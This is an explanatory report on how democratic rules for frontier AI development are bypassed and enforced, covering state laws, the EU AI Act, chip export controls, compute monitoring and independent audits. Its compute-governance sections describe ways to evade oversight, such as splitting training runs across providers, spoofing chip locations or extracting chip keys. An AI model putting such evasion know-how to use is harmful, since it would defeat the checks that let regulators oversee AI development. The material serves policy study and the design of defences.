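# Preventing the circumvention of democratic rules on AI development

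## What the rules on AI development are and how they get bypassed

Democratic rules on AI development are binding requirements that elected legislatures, and the agencies and courts working under their laws, place on the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Most of these rules are very new. California's law on frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models, took effect in January 2026, and the European Union gained the power to fine such companies only that August. Circumvention loosely means what people do to escape a rule's effect, from breaking it in secret to getting it rewritten. The subject is hard largely because some of this is criminal and some is ordinary politics.

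### Chips, training and weights

An AI model covered by these laws is a file containing a huge quantity of numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are close to random. Developers then run text, code and images through the model, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions slightly. After enough rounds, the model can write software or answer questions about chemistry. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, and copying the file costs almost nothing.

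Training an advanced AI model is expensive because it takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Only a few firms can supply these chips, including the designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. Lawmakers measure the size of a training run by its number of arithmetic operations, known as floating-point operations or FLOP, and three US states have set their threshold at 10^26. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' guide to the latest chip rule, lists a performance rating for Nvidia's widely used H100 chip that works out at about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At that rate, one chip would need some 3,200 years to reach the threshold. Ten thousand would need about four months, and longer in practice because real training never reaches the peak rate. A run of that size needs a data centre and a lot of electricity,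 which gives governments something physical to monitor.

### Who makes the rules

Legislatures write the statutes. Agencies fill in the details and do most of the enforcement. For example, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises model developers in the EU. Courts decide what the statutes mean and whether a company owes a penalty. Voters choose the legislators and, less directly, the heads of the agencies.

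In practice, the roles of these bodies overlap. BIS issued its newest chip rule in November 2026, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took that wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

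Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies joined a White House accord that provides for internal monitoring teams and outside audits, but it is voluntary, as CBS News reported in *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. The administration has also tried to override state AI laws without a statute, through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Congress could pass a statute after January 2027, when the Democratic majority that voters elected in November takes over the House. A sponsor of the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, now wants it to keep stronger state laws in force.

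### What is in force in December 2026

| Law | Whom it covers | Central duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations; the main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As in California, with 72 hours to report incidents and a duty to register | Starts 1 January 2027 |
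| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Registration from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of such models on the EU market, with extra duties for the most advanced (presumed above 10^25 operations) | Document the model; for the most advanced, notify the Commission and reduce systemic risks | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
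| US chip export controls | Sellers and holders of advanced chips, in the US and abroad | Obtain a licence before supplying listed buyers, countries or uses | In force since October 2022; rule on rented computing since 19 November 2026 |

Of the three state laws, only California's binds anyone today. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the later date for its two most important duties, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads it the same way in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). News reports often give 2027 as the start of the whole Illinois law instead.

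The state laws share a core idea, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) put into force first. Each large developer must write and publish its own safety framework, then follow it. The framework describes how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The risks covered are death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Developers may not make materially false statements about those risks. A bill analysis for the California Legislature called this a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a year earlier.

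Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have some of the same duties. They must publish a basic report with each new model and report incidents. But the main penalty clause in all three statutes applies only to large frontier developers, so a well-funded newcomer with little revenue would not face that clause's fine for breaching these duties.

The European Commission has stronger tools. It can request access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce a risk, impose fines tied to worldwide turnover, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. The Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* presents these as a fallback when "technical compliance dialogues" with a company fall short. Staffing may limit how often the Commission can use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study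 by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the planned staff and budget of the Commission's AI Office inadequate. The EU has postponed the AI Act's separate rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Export controls apply earlier, to the chips used for training. Since October 2022, BIS has restricted sales of advanced chips to China to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can put into frontier models. The November 2026 rule extends these restrictions to rented computing power. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more computing power than roughly 758 H100 chips provide. A cluster of that size would need over four years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit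 is well below the scale of a frontier training run. The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if their operator starts serving such customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

### Rules on paper and control in practice

A legislature can make a rule binding with a vote, but a model is controlled by whoever holds its weights and the chips that run it, which for frontier models is nearly always a private company. In April 2026 Anthropic, a leading US developer, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could reportedly find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system. The company withheld it from general release and gave access only to a few operators of critical infrastructure. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* pointed out that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing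 it generally. Unauthorised users reportedly gained access within weeks anyway, so even the company did not fully control the model.

The EU's rules already applied to Anthropic that April, but the Commission could not enforce them for another four months, because the AI Act delayed its enforcement powers until a year after the duties took effect. California's law was also in force, but neither it nor New York's lets a regulator halt a release. The Illinois law that followed in July adds audits but does not grant that power either. The Commission could now act in a similar case, at least inside Europe. If it ordered a model withdrawn from the European market, the developer would still have the weights on its servers and could use the model internally or offer it to customers elsewhere.

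### Five routes of bypass

The distance between the written rule and the actual machinery leaves room for five kinds of bypass.

1. Hiding the activity. A trader declares a shipment of chips for a buyer in Southeast Asia and passes it on to a Chinese company that could not have obtained a licence.
2. Arranging the activity to fall outside the definition. A company that may not buy advanced chips rents time on the same chips in another country.
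3. Misleading the checker. A developer tells the state that it ran every test in its safety framework when it skipped several.
4. Bending the rule or its enforcer. A company under investigation pays for the election campaign of the official who can close the case.
5. Breaking the rule and paying the fine. A large developer never files the disclosure statement that New York requires and treats the penalty as a running cost.

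The fine for failing to file would be small. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) gives it as $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue that brings a company under the law. The state may add other penalties, and a company that trades on its reputation for safety would also risk damaging that reputation.

A company might also combine these routes, for example by splitting off a subsidiary so that a rule no longer reaches it and then concealing who owns the subsidiary. The November chip rule addresses this by requiring sellers to obtain evidence of who owns or controls a data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this evidence, the refusal counts against the sale.

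### Evasion, avoidance and lobbying

Evasion means breaking a rule and hiding the breach. Avoidance means arranging one's affairs so that the rule does not apply, which is legal even when it defeats the rule's purpose. Lobbying means trying to persuade lawmakers or officials to change the rule, which is a right in a democracy. Governments should detect and punish evasion, but to stop a form of avoidance they have to rewrite the rule.

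Chip rental shows how uncertain the line between the first two can be. From October 2023 the export rules barred shipments to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but didn't state whether that covered a Chinese customer who only rented the chips' computing power. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the export regulations. It had also pressed Congress to pass a bill on remote access, which suggests that it doubted its own authority. Data centres went up across Southeast Asia, partly to serve Chinese renters, and this looked like a clear case of avoidance. In November 2026 BIS said that its 2023 rule had covered such arrangements all along, at least where the Chinese company was a data centre's main user. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims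 about past deals "contestable", and the companies have a decent argument, given this history. If BIS is right, some of them broke the law for three years while believing they had found a legal way around it.

Lobbying can shade into regulatory capture, in which influence turns a rule or its enforcer towards an industry's private ends. The same chip rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises affected companies to consider raising their concerns directly or through trade associations, which nobody would call circumvention. But capture often uses the same meetings and donations as ordinary lobbying. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), amendments to the RAISE Act cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Those figures alone don't show whether the industry captured the legislature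 or the legislature struck a reasonable compromise. To tell, one would need to know who asked for the change, what they offered, and whether opponents had a fair chance to answer.

### Who the actors are

Companies, including chip sellers and data centre operators as well as developers, have the most ways to bypass the rules. Smugglers move hardware. Foreign states can sponsor the theft of model weights or shelter developers whom other countries' laws would restrict. Employees could take weights or secrets from their company, but they are also best placed to report a breach. California and Illinois protect certain safety staff who do so. Officials can bypass a rule by delaying enforcement, granting exemptions or claiming powers that the law does not give them.

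Politicians often call people who bypass the rules "bad actors", but they disagree about who those people are. When the US Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence task force in November 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche spoke of "bad actors at home or abroad", as MeriTalk reported in *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the founding memorandum lists foreign states, transnational criminal organisations, and individuals or companies engaged in unlawful conduct, but not American officials. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois did blame people in government. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, Dougherty (2026) quotes him attributing federal inaction to the number of people in Washington who are "captive to special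 interests".

The new task force has also absorbed an older one, which the president ordered created solely to challenge state AI laws. The administration sees those challenges as defending national policy against onerous local rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sees them as an attempt to displace state law without authority. In that view, the enforcers are themselves circumventing a democratic rule. The state statutes offer little help here, since they exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definition of catastrophic risk, and in New York and Illinois only a nongovernmental "person" can be a developer. It is safer to identify the conduct and the rule it bypasses than to classify people as good or bad.

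There are four views on where to focus enforcement. Some people favor controls on AI chips, some favor independent audits and mandatory disclosure, and some favor limits on the power of both companies and governments. Others would rely on making society more resilient, because they believe tight control will fail or cost too much. These groups disagree on six questions. Do the laws cover the AI development that matters? Can governments keep advanced chips from barred buyers? Can rules still be enforced once someone copies a model or builds one abroad? Can outsiders tell whether a developer complies? Can penalties and courts deter the largest developers? Can money or executive power weaken the rules?

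## The case for enforcing rules through AI chips

Frontier AI laws apply above a compute threshold, but developers report their own training compute. Ansari (2026) reviewed EU, US and British policy in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found no independent technical means of checking those reports. Supporters of enforcement through chips want governments to check them against the hardware. Some also want chips that stop working without a valid licence.

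### Why chips are easier to govern than software

Much of this thinking goes back to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. It starts from the three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". People can copy data and algorithms almost for free, and any number of people can use them at once. Compute depends on chips, which are physical objects and cannot be sent over the internet.

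The case for enforcing rules through AI chips relies on three properties. Frontier training is detectable because a large data centre and its power use are hard to hide. Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse to deliver them and a cloud company can close an account. Compute is also quantifiable, and regulators have no comparable way to measure an algorithm. If a customer rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days, a regulator can calculate that the customer performed at most about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold in the state laws.

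Rules are easier to enforce through AI chips because so few companies make them. In 2023 the world had fewer than two dozen factories for chips below 14 nanometres, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made leading-edge chips. The most advanced factories also depend on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A government with authority over a handful of firms can therefore regulate most of the world's supply.

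Control over chips also lets a government act before any harm occurs. Most law punishes people afterwards, which works when the offender can pay for the damage. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield argue in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) that prevention makes more sense for catastrophes so large that no company could compensate the victims.

Enforcing rules through chips gets harder because developers keep learning to train equally good models with less compute. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield reply that as long as extra compute keeps improving models, the most capable ones will come from a few very large spenders, whom governments can watch. Watching them may be enough to enforce rules on the most capable models, but it does not help with small, specialised models that turn out to be dangerous. AlphaFold 2, which predicts how proteins fold, needed fewer than 10^23 operations, under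 a thousandth of the state threshold. A limit low enough to cover a model of that size would also cover many harmless ones.

### Registries and customer checks

A chip registry would resemble the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium. The factory would give each chip a unique identifier, and the manufacturer would record who bought it and where it will operate. Owners would report when they resell, move or destroy a chip. Inspectors could then compare the chips in a data centre with the registry and investigate any that are missing. Smugglers can forge printed serial numbers, so some engineers propose deriving the identifier from tiny manufacturing differences in the silicon, though this needs more research.

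*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for a "pause button" that would let governments halt all training above an agreed size. It would combine a worldwide registry, customer checks, production quotas and limits inside the chips.

A chip registry tracks who owns chips, but many developers rent them from cloud providers. Know-your-customer checks would require these providers to establish who a customer is and who ultimately owns it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that providers already collect names, payment details and internet addresses, though customers can fake much of this. For the few customers who want enough chips to train a frontier model, it suggests commissioning intelligence reports on their owners, as banks sometimes do for high-risk clients. The provider would then add up the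 customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached a legal threshold.

Customers could respond by splitting a training run among several providers. Ansari cites a calculation by the research institute RAND that BLOOM, an open model trained with about 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could have been disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 each. To catch this, providers would have to share information. Heim and colleagues also recommend recording both a customer's total operations and how fast its chips can work, because a customer with enough chips for a frontier run stands out even if it switches providers before that total gets large.

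Cloud checks have a bigger gap because several leading developers own their data centres or partner closely with companies that do. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to this internal use. But a company would then be checking itself, so a regulator would still need inspections or some evidence from the chips.

### Recognising a training run

Cloud providers normally cannot see a customer's code or data, but they can see which chips the customer ordered, for how long, how much power the machines draw and how much data passes between them. Training is recognisable because tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular ways and have little contact with the internet. A model answering users' questions needs constant internet traffic.

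Heim and colleagues describe how a provider could use this pattern:

1. The provider lists the hardware set-ups it offers that could train a frontier model.
2. It runs or simulates known jobs on each set-up and records their power use and data traffic.
3. It uses these records to set thresholds, or to train a classifier, that can tell one kind of job from another.
4. When a customer requests one of these set-ups, the provider checks the customer's identity and asks what the chips are for.
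5. It compares the answer with the classifier's result, and staff investigate if the two conflict or the result is uncertain.

In one published test, classifiers trained on records from an MIT computing cluster were 95% accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. The task would be harder in real conditions, because researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and did not have customers trying to fool them.

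A classifier that is 95% accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of a provider's 1,000 workloads are undeclared training runs, and that the classifier correctly identifies 95% of those runs and 95% of the other workloads. It would catch nine or ten of the runs but also flag about 50 of the other 990 workloads, so only about 10 of its roughly 60 alarms would be real. If the provider reported every alarm to a regulator, about five in six of the customers it named would have done nothing wrong.

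The provider can improve these odds without a better classifier by first discarding every workload too small to matter, a kind of filter that Heim and colleagues recommend. This works because frontier training runs are much larger than nearly every other workload in a data centre. If 50 workloads remain, including all 10 undeclared runs, the same classifier flags only two innocent customers, and more than 80% of the workloads it flags are undeclared runs.

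A customer could disguise a job by changing how it uses the chips, though this would probably slow the job down. Billing records are much harder for the customer to falsify because the provider keeps them. The provider can use them to calculate the most compute the customer could have used, and then estimate the actual amount. Since chips run below their peak rate in real training, Heim and colleagues assume 34% of that rate in one calculation. At that rate, the customer with 40,000 H100s could perform about 10^26 operations in 90 days, just enough to reach the threshold.

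### Checking where a chip is

A government can send inspectors to check that an exported chip has stayed where it belongs. Inspections work, but they are slow and expensive. Video tours are cheaper, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that a dishonest owner could stage one or generate the footage with AI. Satellite positioning is also unreliable. Researchers built a device for about $200 that feeds a receiver a false GPS position, and satellite signals may not reach chips inside a data centre.

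A more promising method uses the time that a message takes to reach the chip and return. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* explains the principle:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge.
2. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it.
3. The server checks the signature, which confirms the chip's identity, and measures how long the exchange took.
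4. It halves the time and multiplies it by the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200 km per millisecond, to find the greatest possible distance.

If a server contacts a chip and gets a reply within 8 ms, the chip is within 800 km, because the signal took at most 4 ms each way. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make light in the fibre travel faster. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away. IAPS suggests setting a strict time limit and treating any chip that misses it as possibly in a forbidden country.

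The limit on reply time depends on how far the server is from the nearest restricted country. Qingdao, on the Chinese coast, is about 600 km from Seoul, so a chip there could reply to a server in Seoul within 8 ms, and only a reply in under 6 ms would rule Qingdao out. Regulators would need many servers in East Asia and eastern Europe, but only a few each for North America and Australia, which are far from any restricted country.

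Internet traffic takes detours, so some chips in permitted locations would reply too slowly to pass. A message from Moscow to New York, for example, might travel 11,050 km instead of the direct 7,500 km. Radio signals also travel faster than light in fibre, at nearly 300 km per millisecond. To rule out every trick, a regulator would have to assume that speed, and the 8 ms reply would then show only that the chip was within 1,200 km. In IAPS's informal tests, this stricter standard often failed to clear chips that were close by, perhaps more than half the time.

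A determined adversary could also extract a chip's secret key and have a different computer, close to the server, answer for it. Hackers who controlled a third of the servers could shift a chip's apparent position by about 700 km. IAPS concludes that skilled states could sometimes defeat the system, but compares it to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through. The system costs under $1 million to set up and run for several years.

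Nvidia has since built a version of this. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described software that estimates a chip's location from its communication delays with Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some foreign AI cloud companies to use its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, which began as an optional service, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. But Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for companies that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

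### Meters and licences inside the chip

Regulators can't tell what a chip is computing from its location. An on-chip meter would count the chip's operations, so regulators could directly check the total a developer reports. Ansari compares three meter designs.

The cheapest option reuses counters already in Nvidia's H100 chip. Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and an owner with access to the chip's low-level software could interfere with them. They might still be good enough for cooperative companies under domestic regulation.

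Another design scatters thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many circuits, but all of them are physically exposed. Ansari also doubts that such small circuits leave room for proper defences.

The most ambitious design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure and passes all the chip's data through that processor. If someone breaks the seal, the processor erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip. One strong enclosure is easier to defend than thousands of exposed circuits, but a single flaw in it could defeat the whole system. Nobody has published figures on how much this design would slow the chip.

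Licences let the hardware enforce a limit on computation as well as measure how much is used. In the most detailed proposal, the chip generates a random number and sends it to a licensing authority. If the authority approves, it returns a signed licence that contains that number and an allowance of operations. The chip checks the signature against a key built into its circuits, and the random number stops the owner from reusing an old licence. The chip then subtracts the operations it performs from the allowance. A licence for 2.6 × 10^21 operations would let an H100 run at full speed for 30 days.

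When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new licence. A less strict scheme from RAND would instead slow the chip to 1% of its normal speed. Intel already uses a similar commercial model, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to propose next year that advanced chips check for a licence before they connect, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

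All of these devices would sit in buildings that the regulated company controls. Ansari expects an ordinary company to attack the software, which existing protections could mostly prevent. A well-funded criminal group could try to read secret keys from tiny changes in a chip's power use. A state laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. The greater danger is that a state inserts a flaw during design or manufacturing, which would affect every chip produced. Ansari therefore aims for less than perfect security. Cheating should cost companies and criminals more than complying, and tampering by states should leave evidence that inspectors can find.

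### What works now and what would take years

Ansari's survey covers 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. It sorts them into four grades of feasibility, and several appear in more than one grade because they have both simple and advanced versions.

| Grade | Meaning | Main mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud usage records; classification of cooperative customers' workloads; rough power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; closing cloud accounts; export controls; reporting duties above a compute threshold |
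| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Know-your-customer checks; chip registries; location checks in software; classification that resists evasion; attestation with existing commercial technology; external limits on cluster size; wider controls on chip production |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but with no working prototype | On-chip metering; proof of how a developer trained a model; attestation that resists states; off-switches; licences that the hardware enforces |
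| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to building it | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties; limits on networking built into the chip |

Most of the methods that work now depend on a provider's records, an inspector's visit or a company's cooperation. Methods that would work against an unwilling owner are mostly still in research. Ansari's survey cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. If work had started when the survey came out in April 2026, the chips would be widespread enough between late 2031 and spring 2034. By then chip production may be less concentrated, and governments could have lost the leverage to require the meters.

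The grades are based on published research, not new tests, and they can go out of date. In April, Ansari graded software location checks as near-term, and by the end of November Nvidia was making them compulsory for some customers. But that was a software update for existing chips. Meters and off-switches that can withstand tampering by their owners need new hardware, so they are less likely to arrive unexpectedly early.

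### Privacy, sabotage and kill switches

Many of the privacy concerns come from supporters of chip governance. Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring could expose personal data and trade secrets. Their main remedy is to exempt small-scale computing. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield add that ordinary users would barely notice know-your-customer checks if these applied only to direct buyers of very large amounts of compute. Providers can classify workloads largely from records they already keep for billing and maintenance, though Heim and colleagues acknowledge that detailed readings from individual machines might still reveal something about the customer's data.

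Location checks expose less information. In IAPS's scheme, the chip's owner states the chip's rough location and a server tests that claim, rather than secretly tracking the chip. The result is often accurate only to within hundreds of kilometres.

Nvidia objects to built-in remote controls on security grounds. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which it published in August 2025, calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Hospitals use Nvidia's chips in scanners and airports use them in radar, so an attacker who took over the controls could do enormous damage. Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers soon found flaws in it. Nvidia accepts optional software that customers control, but compares a hardwired kill switch to a car dealer keeping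 a remote control for the parking brake.

Nvidia was also defending itself against China's internet regulator, which had accused it of putting kill switches and tracking functions into its chips, according to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*. Nvidia denied this, and any sign that the denial was false could have driven away customers well beyond China.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act, a pending US bill that would require location checks, reply that Nvidia is attacking something they have not proposed. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, quotes a clause under which the bill does not require any mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group says that the bill forbids these mechanisms, but the clause only means that the bill does not require them. Still, a system that reports a chip's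 location cannot turn the chip off.

The industry has also questioned whether location checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, though they never put it in writing and the company has not confirmed it. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence of Nvidia's ability to comply than Foster's recollection. Nvidia can point out that the tool is software and not a hardwired control, but installing it is no longer optional for some cloud companies.

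Nvidia's argument is much stronger against licences and off-switches, because anyone who held the signing keys, stole them or broke the licensing system could stop other people's computers. Designers have suggested that governments limit licences to chips in large AI data centres, which would leave out hospital scanners. They have also suggested that chips slow down instead of stopping, and that chipmakers publish their security designs for outside experts to inspect. These measures would limit the damage from an attack, but nobody has tested them on a working system.

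Governments would also have to settle who controls the system. The US government has the most influence over chip production today, and countries that import chips have good reason to resist a system that would let Washington switch off their data centres. Some designers would require a majority of a group of governments to approve a shutdown, but no one has worked out the details. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which supporters often cite as a model, inspects nuclear facilities with the consent of their governments and cannot shut them down remotely.

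## The case for independent audits and mandatory disclosure

A meter on a chip could show that a developer performed 3 × 10^26 operations, but not whether the developer tested the resulting model for dangerous abilities, fixed the problems it found or described the results honestly. These are the main duties in the new state laws. The evidence of whether a developer has met them is in its test logs and internal messages, its staff's knowledge, and the models themselves. Supporters of independent audits want outsiders to have a legal right to examine that evidence.

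California's law relies mostly on the developer's own account. If a developer falsely implies in its report that it ran a test, outsiders will probably not find out unless an employee speaks up or the model causes visible harm. Illinois added a yearly audit, which the law firm Cooley's briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The bill met little opposition in the legislature. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate.

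### How a compliance audit works

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons before staff use the model internally. An audit of that promise under the Illinois law would go roughly like this:

1. The developer publishes the framework.
2. Its staff keep evidence as they work, such as the date of each test, the version of the model, its raw answers and the name of the manager who approved internal use.
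3. The auditor obtains the unredacted framework and any other materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and compares the dates.
4. The auditor writes up the finding. If staff started using the model on 3 March and the test finished on 20 March, that is a deviation from the framework, and the auditor explains it and recommends a remedy.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.
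6. The developer changes its procedures. The attorney general can also sue over the breach, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects auditors to ask whether the people responsible for safety have enough authority and resources to do the job.

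This process depends heavily on the first two steps. If the developer promises only "appropriate testing" in its framework, the auditor has almost nothing to check. If staff kept no dated records, the auditor has to rely on what they remember. The fifth step also has a weakness, because the developer redacts the audit report before the state sees it. The developer must keep an unredacted copy, but the attorney general would presumably have to ask for it.

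### What an auditor can learn at each level of access

An auditor with only public documents can check that a framework exists, covers the required topics and agrees with the developer's other statements, but cannot confirm that any test took place.

An auditor with access to the model can repeat the tests, but the results can still mislead because a model may refuse a dangerous request that it is able to carry out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became the nonprofit METR, had this problem when it tested an early version of GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes ARC's conclusion that a reliable judgement would require experiments on the final version of the model, including fine-tuning done by ARC itself. Fine-tuning is a short period of extra training that can remove a model's refusals and reveal what it can do. METR describes its early work with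 developers as informal pilots and has called for formal agreements that guarantee access.

An auditor can learn how a developer made its decisions from internal records and staff. When METR (2025) reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, the company gave it unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Documents written when the decisions were made are hard to tailor to an auditor's questions, and interviews allow follow-up questions. But a reviewer who sees only the documents a company selects cannot know what the company left out.

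An auditor who can search the company's systems directly has less of this problem. Anthropic has since announced that it is giving a METR team "employee-like access". Such access could include unreleased models, which matter because a developer can use a model internally for months before the public hears of it.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute to develop standards for independent audits. The institute has proposed four "assurance levels." The lowest is a time-limited review of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. A common scale would help readers of an audit report see how much the auditor could have missed.

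Greater access also creates more ways for secrets to leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An auditor with access to unreleased weights would be a much more attractive target. The Illinois law therefore lets developers ban note-taking and copying, and require auditors to work on the company's premises. An uncooperative developer could use the same restrictions to slow an audit.

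### Comparing the audit clauses

Congress has several proposals for audits to choose from. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that they then split it into separate bills. The draft's safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which became public in October through reports such as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

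| | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Revenue over $500 million a year | Revenue over $500 million a year | Over three years: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending; stricter duties above $5 billion and from $10 billion | In the framework behind the bill: over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year on AI research |
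| Auditor | Independent third party | Verifier with a federal licence | Independent third party; for the largest companies, also a licensed verifier | Evaluator on a federal register |
| Frequency | Yearly, from 2028 | Every six months | Yearly audit; verifier reports at least every six months | Periodic |
| Main question | Did the developer comply with the act? | Did it comply, and are its safeguards adequate? | Did it follow its framework? For the largest, are its safeguards adequate? | What risks do the developer and its models pose? |

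The most important difference is whether the auditor judges the safety framework itself. An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer kept its promises, so a developer that made weak promises can pass. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and licensed verifiers would assess whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this to putting detailed technical standards in a statute, because methods for reducing risk keep changing.

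Judging adequacy is much harder than checking dates, however. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would have to compare, say, faster drug discovery with a small chance of a mass-casualty attack, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree about the same company. The definition also lets a developer justify more risk by arguing that its model is more useful.

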